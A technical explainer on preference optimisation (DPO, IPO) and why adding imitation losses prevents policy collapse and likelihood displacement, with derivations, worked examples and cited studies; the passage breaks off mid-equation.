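# Adding imitation losses to preference optimisation to prevent policy collapse

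## Preference losses, imitation losses and the reference policy

Preference optimisation trains an AI system from comparisons. A person or a program marks one of two behaviours in the same situation as better, and training shifts the system towards that behaviour. Developers use this method for chatbots, where the behaviours are written answers, and for driving planners and robot controllers, where they are paths or movements. Training can fail by making the system better at separating good behaviour from bad but less likely to produce the good behaviour. Sometimes the system ends up doing something worse than both of the behaviours compared. One common remedy adds a second training signal that rewards copying good behaviour.

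Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, report a policy collapse in a planner that plots the next few seconds of driving for a small electric vehicle. They assembled 9,553 pairs of paths from scenes in Kashiwa, Japan. The better path in each pair was the recorded human drive. The worse one came from an earlier, badly tuned version of the planner and broke at least one rule in an automatic check of driving quality. After training on such pairs alone, the planner predicted an average speed of 46.6 metres per second (167 km/h), up from 4 metres per second, although the vehicle's software caps its speed at 40 km/h. Its plans broke a hard safety limit in all 500 test scenes, whereas the original planner's had broken it in none. Adding a penalty on distance from the human path prevented the collapse at every weight the researchers tried, though at the lowest weight the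 plans still failed a check of ride comfort in 53.3% of scenes.

Most failures are milder. *VL-DPO* (2026) describes a driving planner trained on preference pairs from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. Preference training alone raised the planner's score with human raters but made its paths geometrically less accurate. Combining it with imitation gave the best results. Language models show a related pattern. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to prefer correct solutions of school maths problems to incorrect ones. Under the standard method, the probability of the correct solutions fell during training, even as the gap between them and the incorrect ones kept growing. Researchers call this fall likelihood displacement.

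### Policies, pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible behaviour $y$ in a situation $x$. For a chatbot, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response; for a driving planner, $x$ is the traffic scene and $y$ is the trajectory. A language model builds its response from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

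A preference pair consists of two behaviours for the same $x$. In the usual notation, given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), $y_w$ is the chosen (winning) behaviour and $y_l$ is the rejected (losing) one.

Judges are inconsistent, so a training method needs some account of how quality turns into choices. The usual account is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every behaviour has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that the difference between two rewards sets the odds of the choice:

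$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two behaviours have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A behaviour whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons give information about the difference between rewards but not about their absolute level.

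### From a reward objective to DPO

The older route from comparisons to a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fits a reward model to the comparisons. It then lets the policy generate responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

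The reference policy is normally a copy of the model from just before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. It averages over samples from $P$, so the order matters. In the objective above, the policy comes first, so the penalty averages over the policy's own responses. This is the reverse KL. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over samples from the reference policy instead, or from an expert when the policy is compared with one.

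Suppose the reference policy gives two responses 50% each, and training moves the policy to 99% and 1%. The reverse KL is then 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the policy drops the second response altogether, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite. If the reference policy is instead at 99% and 1% and training moves the policy to an even split, the reverse KL is 1.61 and the forward KL is 0.64. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that forward KL penalises putting too little probability on responses the reference policy gives, while reverse KL discourages responses it would rarely give.

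In 2023 a shortcut made the separate reward model unnecessary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. Write the KL penalty out and divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes one of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log s(x,y)\big], \qquad s(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

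Here $s(x,y)$ is the probability that the reference policy gives a response, scaled up or down according to the response's reward. These scaled numbers do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, turns them into a proper distribution, and because $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the division has no effect on which policy is best. What remains is a reverse KL between the policy and the rescaled reference policy, plus a constant. That KL reaches its minimum, zero, when the two are equal, so the best policy is

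$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula also shows how $\beta$ controls the effect of a reward difference. A reward lead of 1 multiplies the reference odds in favour of the better response by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible response. The trick is to turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

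$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same $x$, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, ask which policy makes the recorded choices most probable, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

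The margin $m_\theta$ is the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses under the policy, minus the same gap under the reference policy. Training usually starts from the reference policy, so the margin starts at zero. It grows as the loss falls.

DPO's loss is derived from a KL-penalised objective but contains no KL term itself. RLHF measures drift from the reference policy on fresh samples from the policy being trained, while DPO evaluates that policy only on two stored responses per prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, describes DPO's distance from the reference policy as static, meaning that the dataset and $\beta$ fix it in advance and no per-sample penalty corrects it during training. Whether the policy stays near its reference then depends on how much the stored pairs constrain it.

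### Imitation losses

An imitation loss uses no comparisons. It takes examples of good behaviour and raises their probability. For text the standard form is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same loss that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

To compute the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a response, a program adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and negates the sum, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* explains. A response with probability 0.5 under the policy has an NLL of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has an NLL of 4.6. Unlike the DPO loss, the NLL depends on the absolute probability of the good response, so making another response less likely does not by itself lower it.

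Planners and robot controllers often output numbers rather than tokens, and there the imitation loss, known as behaviour cloning, is typically a squared error between the planned trajectory $\hat\tau_\theta$ and the demonstrated one $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}} = \|\hat\tau_\theta - \tau\|^2$$

Minimising the squared distance between the planned and recorded paths is equivalent to minimising the NLL if one treats the plan as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, because the log-probability of a point under such a curve falls with its squared distance from the centre. The bell curve has a single peak, so it cannot represent several distinct good paths. If half of good drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared error runs into the obstacle. *ReCogDrive* (2025) reports a version of this problem, in which planners trained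 only to match recorded paths tend towards averaged, suboptimal ones, and still collide or leave the road. Its training method therefore adds reinforcement learning in a simulator, but keeps a cloning loss to prevent collapse while the planner explores.

Imitation also has an exact reading as a KL divergence. Let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrator's distribution. Splitting the logarithm in the forward KL and rearranging gives

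$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) + H(\pi_E)$$

Here $H(\pi_E)$ is the demonstrator's entropy, a measure of how varied its behaviour is. Training cannot change this entropy, so minimising the imitation loss is the same as minimising the forward KL from the demonstrator to the policy. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) states the equivalent result for control, where the average runs over the situations that the expert visited. The loss therefore gives a cloned driving policy no guidance in situations the expert never visited.

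The identity assumes the demonstrator's full distribution, but a dataset is only a sample from it. With one recorded response per prompt, the loss is lowest when the policy gives that response a probability of one, even if the demonstrator would have found a hundred others equally good.

The textbook labels for the two directions of KL are a poor guide to what a policy will forget. Forward KL is called mode-covering because it spreads probability over everything the target does, and reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it can settle on one of the target's behaviours. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on simple bell curves, with one peak standing for old knowledge and another for a new task. When the policy had a single peak, it forgot slightly less of the old knowledge under forward KL, as the labels suggest. When it had two, which the researchers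 consider closer to a real language model, forward KL took probability away from the old peak and reverse KL left it largely intact.

### The combined loss

Adding the imitation loss to the preference loss takes one line:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the imitation weight. Pang and colleagues use this form, dividing the NLL by the length of the response so that long solutions do not dominate. Li and colleagues instead use $(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}$, which ranges from pure DPO at $w=0$ to pure behaviour cloning at $w=1$. Up to an overall factor, $w$ corresponds to $\alpha = w/(1-w)$, so $w = 0.5$ gives the two losses equal coefficients. Equal coefficients do not give the losses equal influence, because a squared distance in metres and a log-probability have no common unit.

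*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the sum of the DPO and imitation losses as minimising the DPO loss while requiring a minimum average log-probability for the chosen responses. The preference term widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, and the imitation term keeps the log-probability of the chosen responses from falling too low.

### What the policy stays close to

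Keeping a policy "close" can mean keeping it close to the chosen responses, to expert demonstrations or to its own starting point.

The chosen responses are the most convenient imitation targets, since the dataset already contains them. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) interpret the NLL term in the combined loss as a forward KL from the distribution of chosen responses. But a chosen response was only preferred to the other response in its pair, so if both are poor, the term trains the policy to imitate the less poor one.

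Expert demonstrations show what a competent person or program did, without an alternative behaviour for comparison. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), a driving-simulator study, distinguishes them from the preferred actions in its preference pairs. Cloning the preferred actions alone gave poor results, worse than cloning the expert demonstrations. The full method combined a preference loss on the pairs with a cloning loss on the demonstrations, and removing either loss hurt performance.

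A KL penalty towards the reference policy preserves whatever the policy did before preference training, good or bad. An imitation loss can serve the same purpose if its examples come from the initial model. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) allows the imitation target to be either the chosen responses or the initial model's own responses. The formula is the same in both cases, so readers have to check the data to know which target a given imitation term has.

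The candidates often overlap in practice. In the Kashiwa study, the chosen paths were human demonstrations. The maths solutions that Pang and colleagues used as chosen responses came mostly from the model itself, filtered for correct answers, so imitating them also kept the policy near its starting point. DPO's reference policy can also come from imitation. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a reference policy on the chosen responses with supervised learning, so staying near the reference means staying near a model that imitates the chosen data.

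## What a pairwise loss leaves undetermined

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's. These two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because every prompt has many other possible responses that nobody judged. Both can shrink as probability moves to the unjudged responses, even while the ratio rises and the loss falls.

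### A worse policy with a lower loss

Cho and colleagues map the loss for a prompt where the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The remaining 0.5 belongs to unjudged responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy and three possible results of training compare as follows.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Unjudged | Chosen ÷ rejected | DPO loss |
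|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.693 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.659 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.9599 | 400 | 0.489 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.198 | 400 | 0.489 |

Policy A doubles the probability of the chosen response and leaves that of the rejected one unchanged. Its margin is $\log 8 - \log 4 = 0.693$, so its loss is $-\log\sigma(0.0693) \approx 0.659$. Policy B divides the probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected one by 1,000. Its margin is $\log 400 - \log 4 = 4.605$, so its loss is about 0.489. B has the lower loss, although it puts 96% of its probability on responses that nobody judged.

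Policy C gives the chosen response 80% of the time, whereas B has collapsed, yet both have the same ratio and therefore the same loss. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help. At $\beta = 1$, A has a loss of 0.405, while B and C both still have a lower loss of 0.010.

Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, a problem that Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem as having too few equations, since training has two probabilities to learn but a target ratio supplies only one constraint. The solutions form a line, with one end where both probabilities are zero.

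The example exaggerates the significance of the 96% figure. A real language model spreads its probability over so many responses that the unjudged ones hold nearly all of it before preference training starts, so 96% would not be alarming there. The problem is that probability can move from good unjudged responses to bad ones without changing the loss.

### Optimal policies that give the worst response

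Liu and colleagues show how bad an optimal policy can be. Their example has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset holds a single pair, in which $a$ beat $b$. Since the reference probabilities of $a$ and $b$ are equal, they cancel, and the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

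The loss reaches its minimum, zero, whenever $\pi(b) = 0$ and $\pi(a)$ is positive. A policy that gives $a$ and $c$ half the time each is therefore optimal, even though $c$ is the worst response. Its average true reward is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675, so minimising the loss can produce a worse policy than the one training began with. Adding an imitation term on $a$ would remove the ambiguity by pushing $\pi(a)$ towards one.

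The example adapts one from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), in which the reference policy never gives the third response, yet one DPO optimum gives it 90% of the time. RLHF could not produce that policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor that depends on the reward, so a response with zero probability stays at zero. This guarantee does not hold in the version where $c$ has a reference probability of 0.1. A reward model fitted to one comparison of $a$ and $b$ might score $c$ too highly, and the KL penalty would then discourage a shift towards $c$ but not rule it out.

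Xu and colleagues prove more generally that any policy RLHF reaches by fitting a reward model to the pairs and optimising it exactly also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimisers that RLHF cannot reach. They tested this on small neural networks with eight prompts and eight responses, using pairs that covered only some of the possible comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar errors on unseen responses, but the explicit KL penalty in PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) limited their effect on the policy.

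*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn any policy that minimises the DPO loss into others that also minimise it. Each new policy comes from multiplying the probabilities of all the judged responses to a prompt by one common factor, small enough to keep their total below one, and distributing the remaining probability over the unjudged responses in any way. That remaining probability can go to excellent answers, refusals or gibberish without changing the loss.

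*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that if a high-quality response is absent from the preference pairs, DPO has no signal that would move the policy towards it, however low the loss becomes. Any change in that response's probability is a side effect of training on the responses in the pairs.

These arguments assume that the probability of each response can be adjusted independently. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so raising the probability of one answer tends to raise that of similar answers too. The arguments establish which policies the loss permits, but which of these training reaches depends on the network's internal representations and on the unequal effects of the chosen and rejected terms. There is some evidence that training can reach the bad ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports experiments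 in which the judged behaviours lost probability during training and some unjudged ones gained a substantial share.

Planners have the same freedom in a different form. Suppose a planner outputs a single speed $v$, which serves as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. The chosen speed is 4 metres per second and the rejected speed is 3. The gap between their log-probabilities is then

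$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v-3)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(v-4)^2 = v - 3.5$$

The gap keeps growing as $v$ passes 4. A planned speed of 46 metres per second has a lower DPO loss than a planned speed of 4, even though planning for 46 makes both judged speeds almost impossible. For a planner of this kind, the loss would not prevent a jump in speed like the one in the Kashiwa study.

### Deterministic preferences and the IPO loss

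DPO is derived from RLHF's objective, which includes a KL penalty to restrain the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that this restraint fades in DPO as preferences become more certain.

Suppose one response always beats another. The Bradley–Terry model gives a preference probability of exactly 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. The formula for the optimal policy divides the reward by $\beta$, but the difference stays infinite for any $\beta$, so the losing response gets a probability of zero.

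Few human preferences are certain, but small samples make them look certain. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three independent judges will all prefer it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the data will then show a preference of 100%. With only one judgement per pair, the recorded preference is always 0% or 100%. The loss has a finite best margin $m$ when the recorded preference is 80%, but not when it is 100%. At 80%, the best margin satisfies $\beta m = \log 4$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the reference ratio by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

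RLHF trains on the same data, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less affected in practice because developers usually regularise the reward model, so it underfits the comparisons and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Stopping training early also keeps the margin finite, but how far the policy moves then depends more on the length of training than on $\beta$.

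Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(m_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The margin now has a target, and the loss penalises overshooting it as much as falling short. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the loss is lowest when the policy's probability ratio is $e^5 \approx 148$ times the reference ratio.

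When there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform and one response is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 1 at every $\beta$. IPO's optimum gives it $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.62 at $\beta = 1$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues saw the same contrast when training small policies on three responses, with each pair compared once and one response winning both its comparisons. DPO drove the winner's probability to 1 at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO's policy stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large.

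IPO limits how far apart the two probabilities move but doesn't fix their values. When there are only two responses, their probabilities must add up to one, so the ratio determines both. A third response removes that constraint. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that if the reference policy covers three responses and the pairs cover only two, IPO has infinitely many optima, all with the same ratio between the judged responses. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, policies with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.00067 or 0.04 and 0.000067 both meet the IPO target. Policy B's margin of 4.6 is much closer to the target of 5 than policy A's 0.69, so IPO ranks B above A, as DPO does.

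For the planner that outputs one speed, a target margin would stop the runaway, because the margin determines the speed when the bell curve's width is fixed. But a whole path consists of many numbers, and the margin constrains only one combination of them, so the plan can still drift in any direction that leaves that combination unchanged.

### Uniqueness under full coverage

Defenders of DPO can reply that all these examples depend on missing data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the DPO optimum is unique if every response has positive probability under the reference policy and a positive chance of appearing in the comparisons.

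The proof gives each response $i$ a score, in effect $s_i = \beta \log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$. The loss for a pair is a strictly convex function of the difference between its two scores, so if every pair can occur, at most one set of differences minimises the total. Only a shared constant could then be added to the scores, but this would multiply every probability by the same factor, and they would no longer sum to one. This last step fails in the worked example because probability can move from the judged responses to the unjudged ones.

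Guo and colleagues arrive at the same condition by splitting the DPO loss into two terms. The first raises the probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers the probability of those that lose more than half. The second does not depend on which response won, and is zero when all the compared responses have the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability. If any response can come up for comparison, only the reference policy meets that condition, so the term holds the policy close to the reference. If only one judged pair comes up, the term is also zero when the pair's probabilities fall from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.004 and 0.001, because both ratios shrink by the same factor. Guo and colleagues therefore keep the second term but add an artificial response to it that represents all unjudged responses. Its probability is one minus the total probability of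 the judged responses.

The reply requires noisy preferences as well as coverage, so that each response sometimes loses. Convexity rules out multiple optima but doesn't guarantee that one exists. If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its lead grows and has no minimum at any finite lead.

A unique optimum may still be the wrong one. Chen and colleagues show that the optimum depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons, unless the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which the preferences do follow that model, the data are unlimited and the optimisation is exact, but the policy cannot represent every distribution. DPO moves this policy in the desired direction, in the opposite direction or not at all, depending on how often each pair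 appears.

Preference datasets for language models cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a dataset of pairs may contain just two for a given prompt. Many datasets also record only one judgement per pair, so they lack the noise that would keep the optimum finite. Kim and colleagues add that the responses often come from a different source than the reference policy, so the pairs can miss much of what the policy would generate, as well as many of the best answers. They recommend training in rounds, with the current policy generating new responses for comparison each time. This extends coverage to responses that the policy has started to favour, though each round still samples only a handful per prompt.

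## How training lowers the probability of preferred behaviour

Gradient descent can reach the bad policies that the loss permits, for two reasons. First, making an unlikely response less likely is an easy way to widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, while making a likely response more likely adds little. Second, the same parameters determine the probabilities of both responses, so an update meant for one also changes the other.

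### The unequal push on chosen and rejected responses

Write $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The slopes of the DPO loss with respect to them are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta c}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta c}{\pi_l}, \qquad c = \sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$$

The weight $c$ is 0.5 when the margin is zero and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so these signs raise $\pi_w$ and lower $\pi_l$, as intended. But the slope for the rejected response is $\pi_w/\pi_l$ times as steep as the slope for the chosen one. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.001, it is 400 times as steep.

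Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace several of DPO's failures to this ratio. As the rejected response becomes less likely, its slope steepens and its probability falls faster. The weight $c$ does little to slow this fall. At $\beta = 0.1$, a thousandfold fall in $\pi_l$ at most halves $c$, because $1000^{0.1} \approx 2$, while $1/\pi_l$ grows a thousandfold. The "3D" stands for a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation of training into only suppressing those responses, and dispersion of probability to responses outside the dataset.

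They reproduced all three effects in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability. The effects were mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, which imitates pairs sampled from the policy itself. In that version, the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6. In the other versions, the chosen responses, the rejected responses or both started at 0.02, as if they came from another source.

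The factor of $1/\pi_l$ overstates the push, because a network sets probabilities indirectly. It gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, find that the push on a single token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. For a rejected token, this factor rises from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.999 at a probability of 0.001, so the push still strengthens as it lowers the probability, but it only about doubles. For a chosen token, the factor falls from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, which slows training down.

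The chosen response can also add only a limited amount to the margin, because its log-probability cannot rise above zero. If its probability is already 0.9, it can add at most 0.105. The log-probability of the rejected response has no lower limit, so most of a large margin has to come from lowering it.

Mao and colleagues argue that the weight $c$ prevents the rapid collapse that DPO would otherwise suffer if its loss simply raised one log-probability and lowered another. The weight works badly for maths problems, where two solutions may differ by a single token. Suppose the policy gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, and the reference policy gives them equal probabilities. The margin is then $\log 16 = 2.77$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43. Training therefore continues to widen the margin nearly as strongly as at the start,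 although the correct token is already 16 times as likely as the wrong one.

Even so, the unequal push cannot by itself make the chosen response less likely. Take three tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 (chosen), 0.1 (rejected) and 0.3 (unjudged). A step that only lowers the rejected token changes the three logits by +0.6, −0.9 and +0.3, in units of the step size. The most likely token gains most, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) named the squeezing effect. A step that only raises the chosen token changes the logits by +0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. DPO takes both steps with equal weight, so the total is +1, −1 and 0, and the chosen token becomes more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues prove this in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) for any network that trains only its last layer on one pair of single-token responses. The chosen response can become less likely only if the update changes something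 that the responses share.

### Entangled gradients

In a full network, the responses share nearly everything. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the network's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that for a small step the log-probabilities change by approximately

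$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta c$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the parameter changes that raise the probability of one response also raise that of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence between the two responses gradient entanglement. The margin always grows, because its change is $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$. But the two log-probabilities can move in three ways, as these invented numbers illustrate.

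| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

The log-probability of the chosen response falls when the inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients exceeds the squared norm of the chosen gradient. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger, which makes it more common for both log-probabilities to fall than for both to rise. On a dataset of summaries, both fell in Llama-3 8B, while both rose towards the end of training in Mistral 7B. A rise in both is also a problem if the rejected responses are unsafe.

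Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived the same condition for probabilities instead of log-probabilities and tracked it in a small Qwen model. The difference $\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ started positive and later turned negative. Matching this change in sign, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout.

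Entanglement comes largely from the words that two responses share. Suppose the chosen answer is "Positive sentiment", the rejected answer is "Negative sentiment", and the policy gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". DPO pushes the word's logit up by 0.1 in the first context and down by 0.2 in the second. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, both updates affect both contexts, and the logit falls by about 0.1 in each. The chosen answer therefore loses probability on a word that both answers contain. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this result for pairs that differ in one token, assuming that the shared words after that token are more likely in the chosen response than in the rejected one. In the chosen response, the differing token gains probability, the tokens before it keep the same probability, and the tokens after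 it lose probability, so a longer shared ending means a larger loss.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the mood of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. Adding "sentiment" to the answers made the chosen one less likely during training, and adding "sentiment based on my judgement" lowered its probability further. The gradients for the words "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel. However, the measured gradients never met the theory's condition for the chosen answer to become less likely, even in the runs where it did. They suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose in those runs.

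### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues gave likelihood displacement its name and a formal definition. It occurs when training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

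Displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Few answers to a maths problem are correct, so almost any displacement on such a problem is catastrophic. An open question has many acceptable answers, so losing one wording may not matter.

In one set of experiments, each prompt gave a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked the model to answer in one word whether it would make that statement. The model had a short round of supervised training, then 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". When the same model was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to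 0.39, and the words that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

The best-known case is a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the steepest drop in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01. The probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average within the first five steps, so training meant to favour one form of refusal over another made the model more likely to agree. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". Replacing DPO with IPO, whose squared error stops the margin from growing without limit, gave a similar result. "Yes" gained 0.50 by step 25 before "no" overtook it.

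A theorem explains how "Yes" can gain from a comparison in which it does not appear. A language model summarises the prompt as a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. It also stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, called the token's unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Razin and colleagues treat both kinds of vector as trainable and assume very small steps. For one pair of single-token responses under DPO, the chosen token's log-probability then changes at the rate

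$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_w = \beta c\Big[a - (1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\langle W_w, W_l\rangle - \sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi_z\,\langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle\Big]$$

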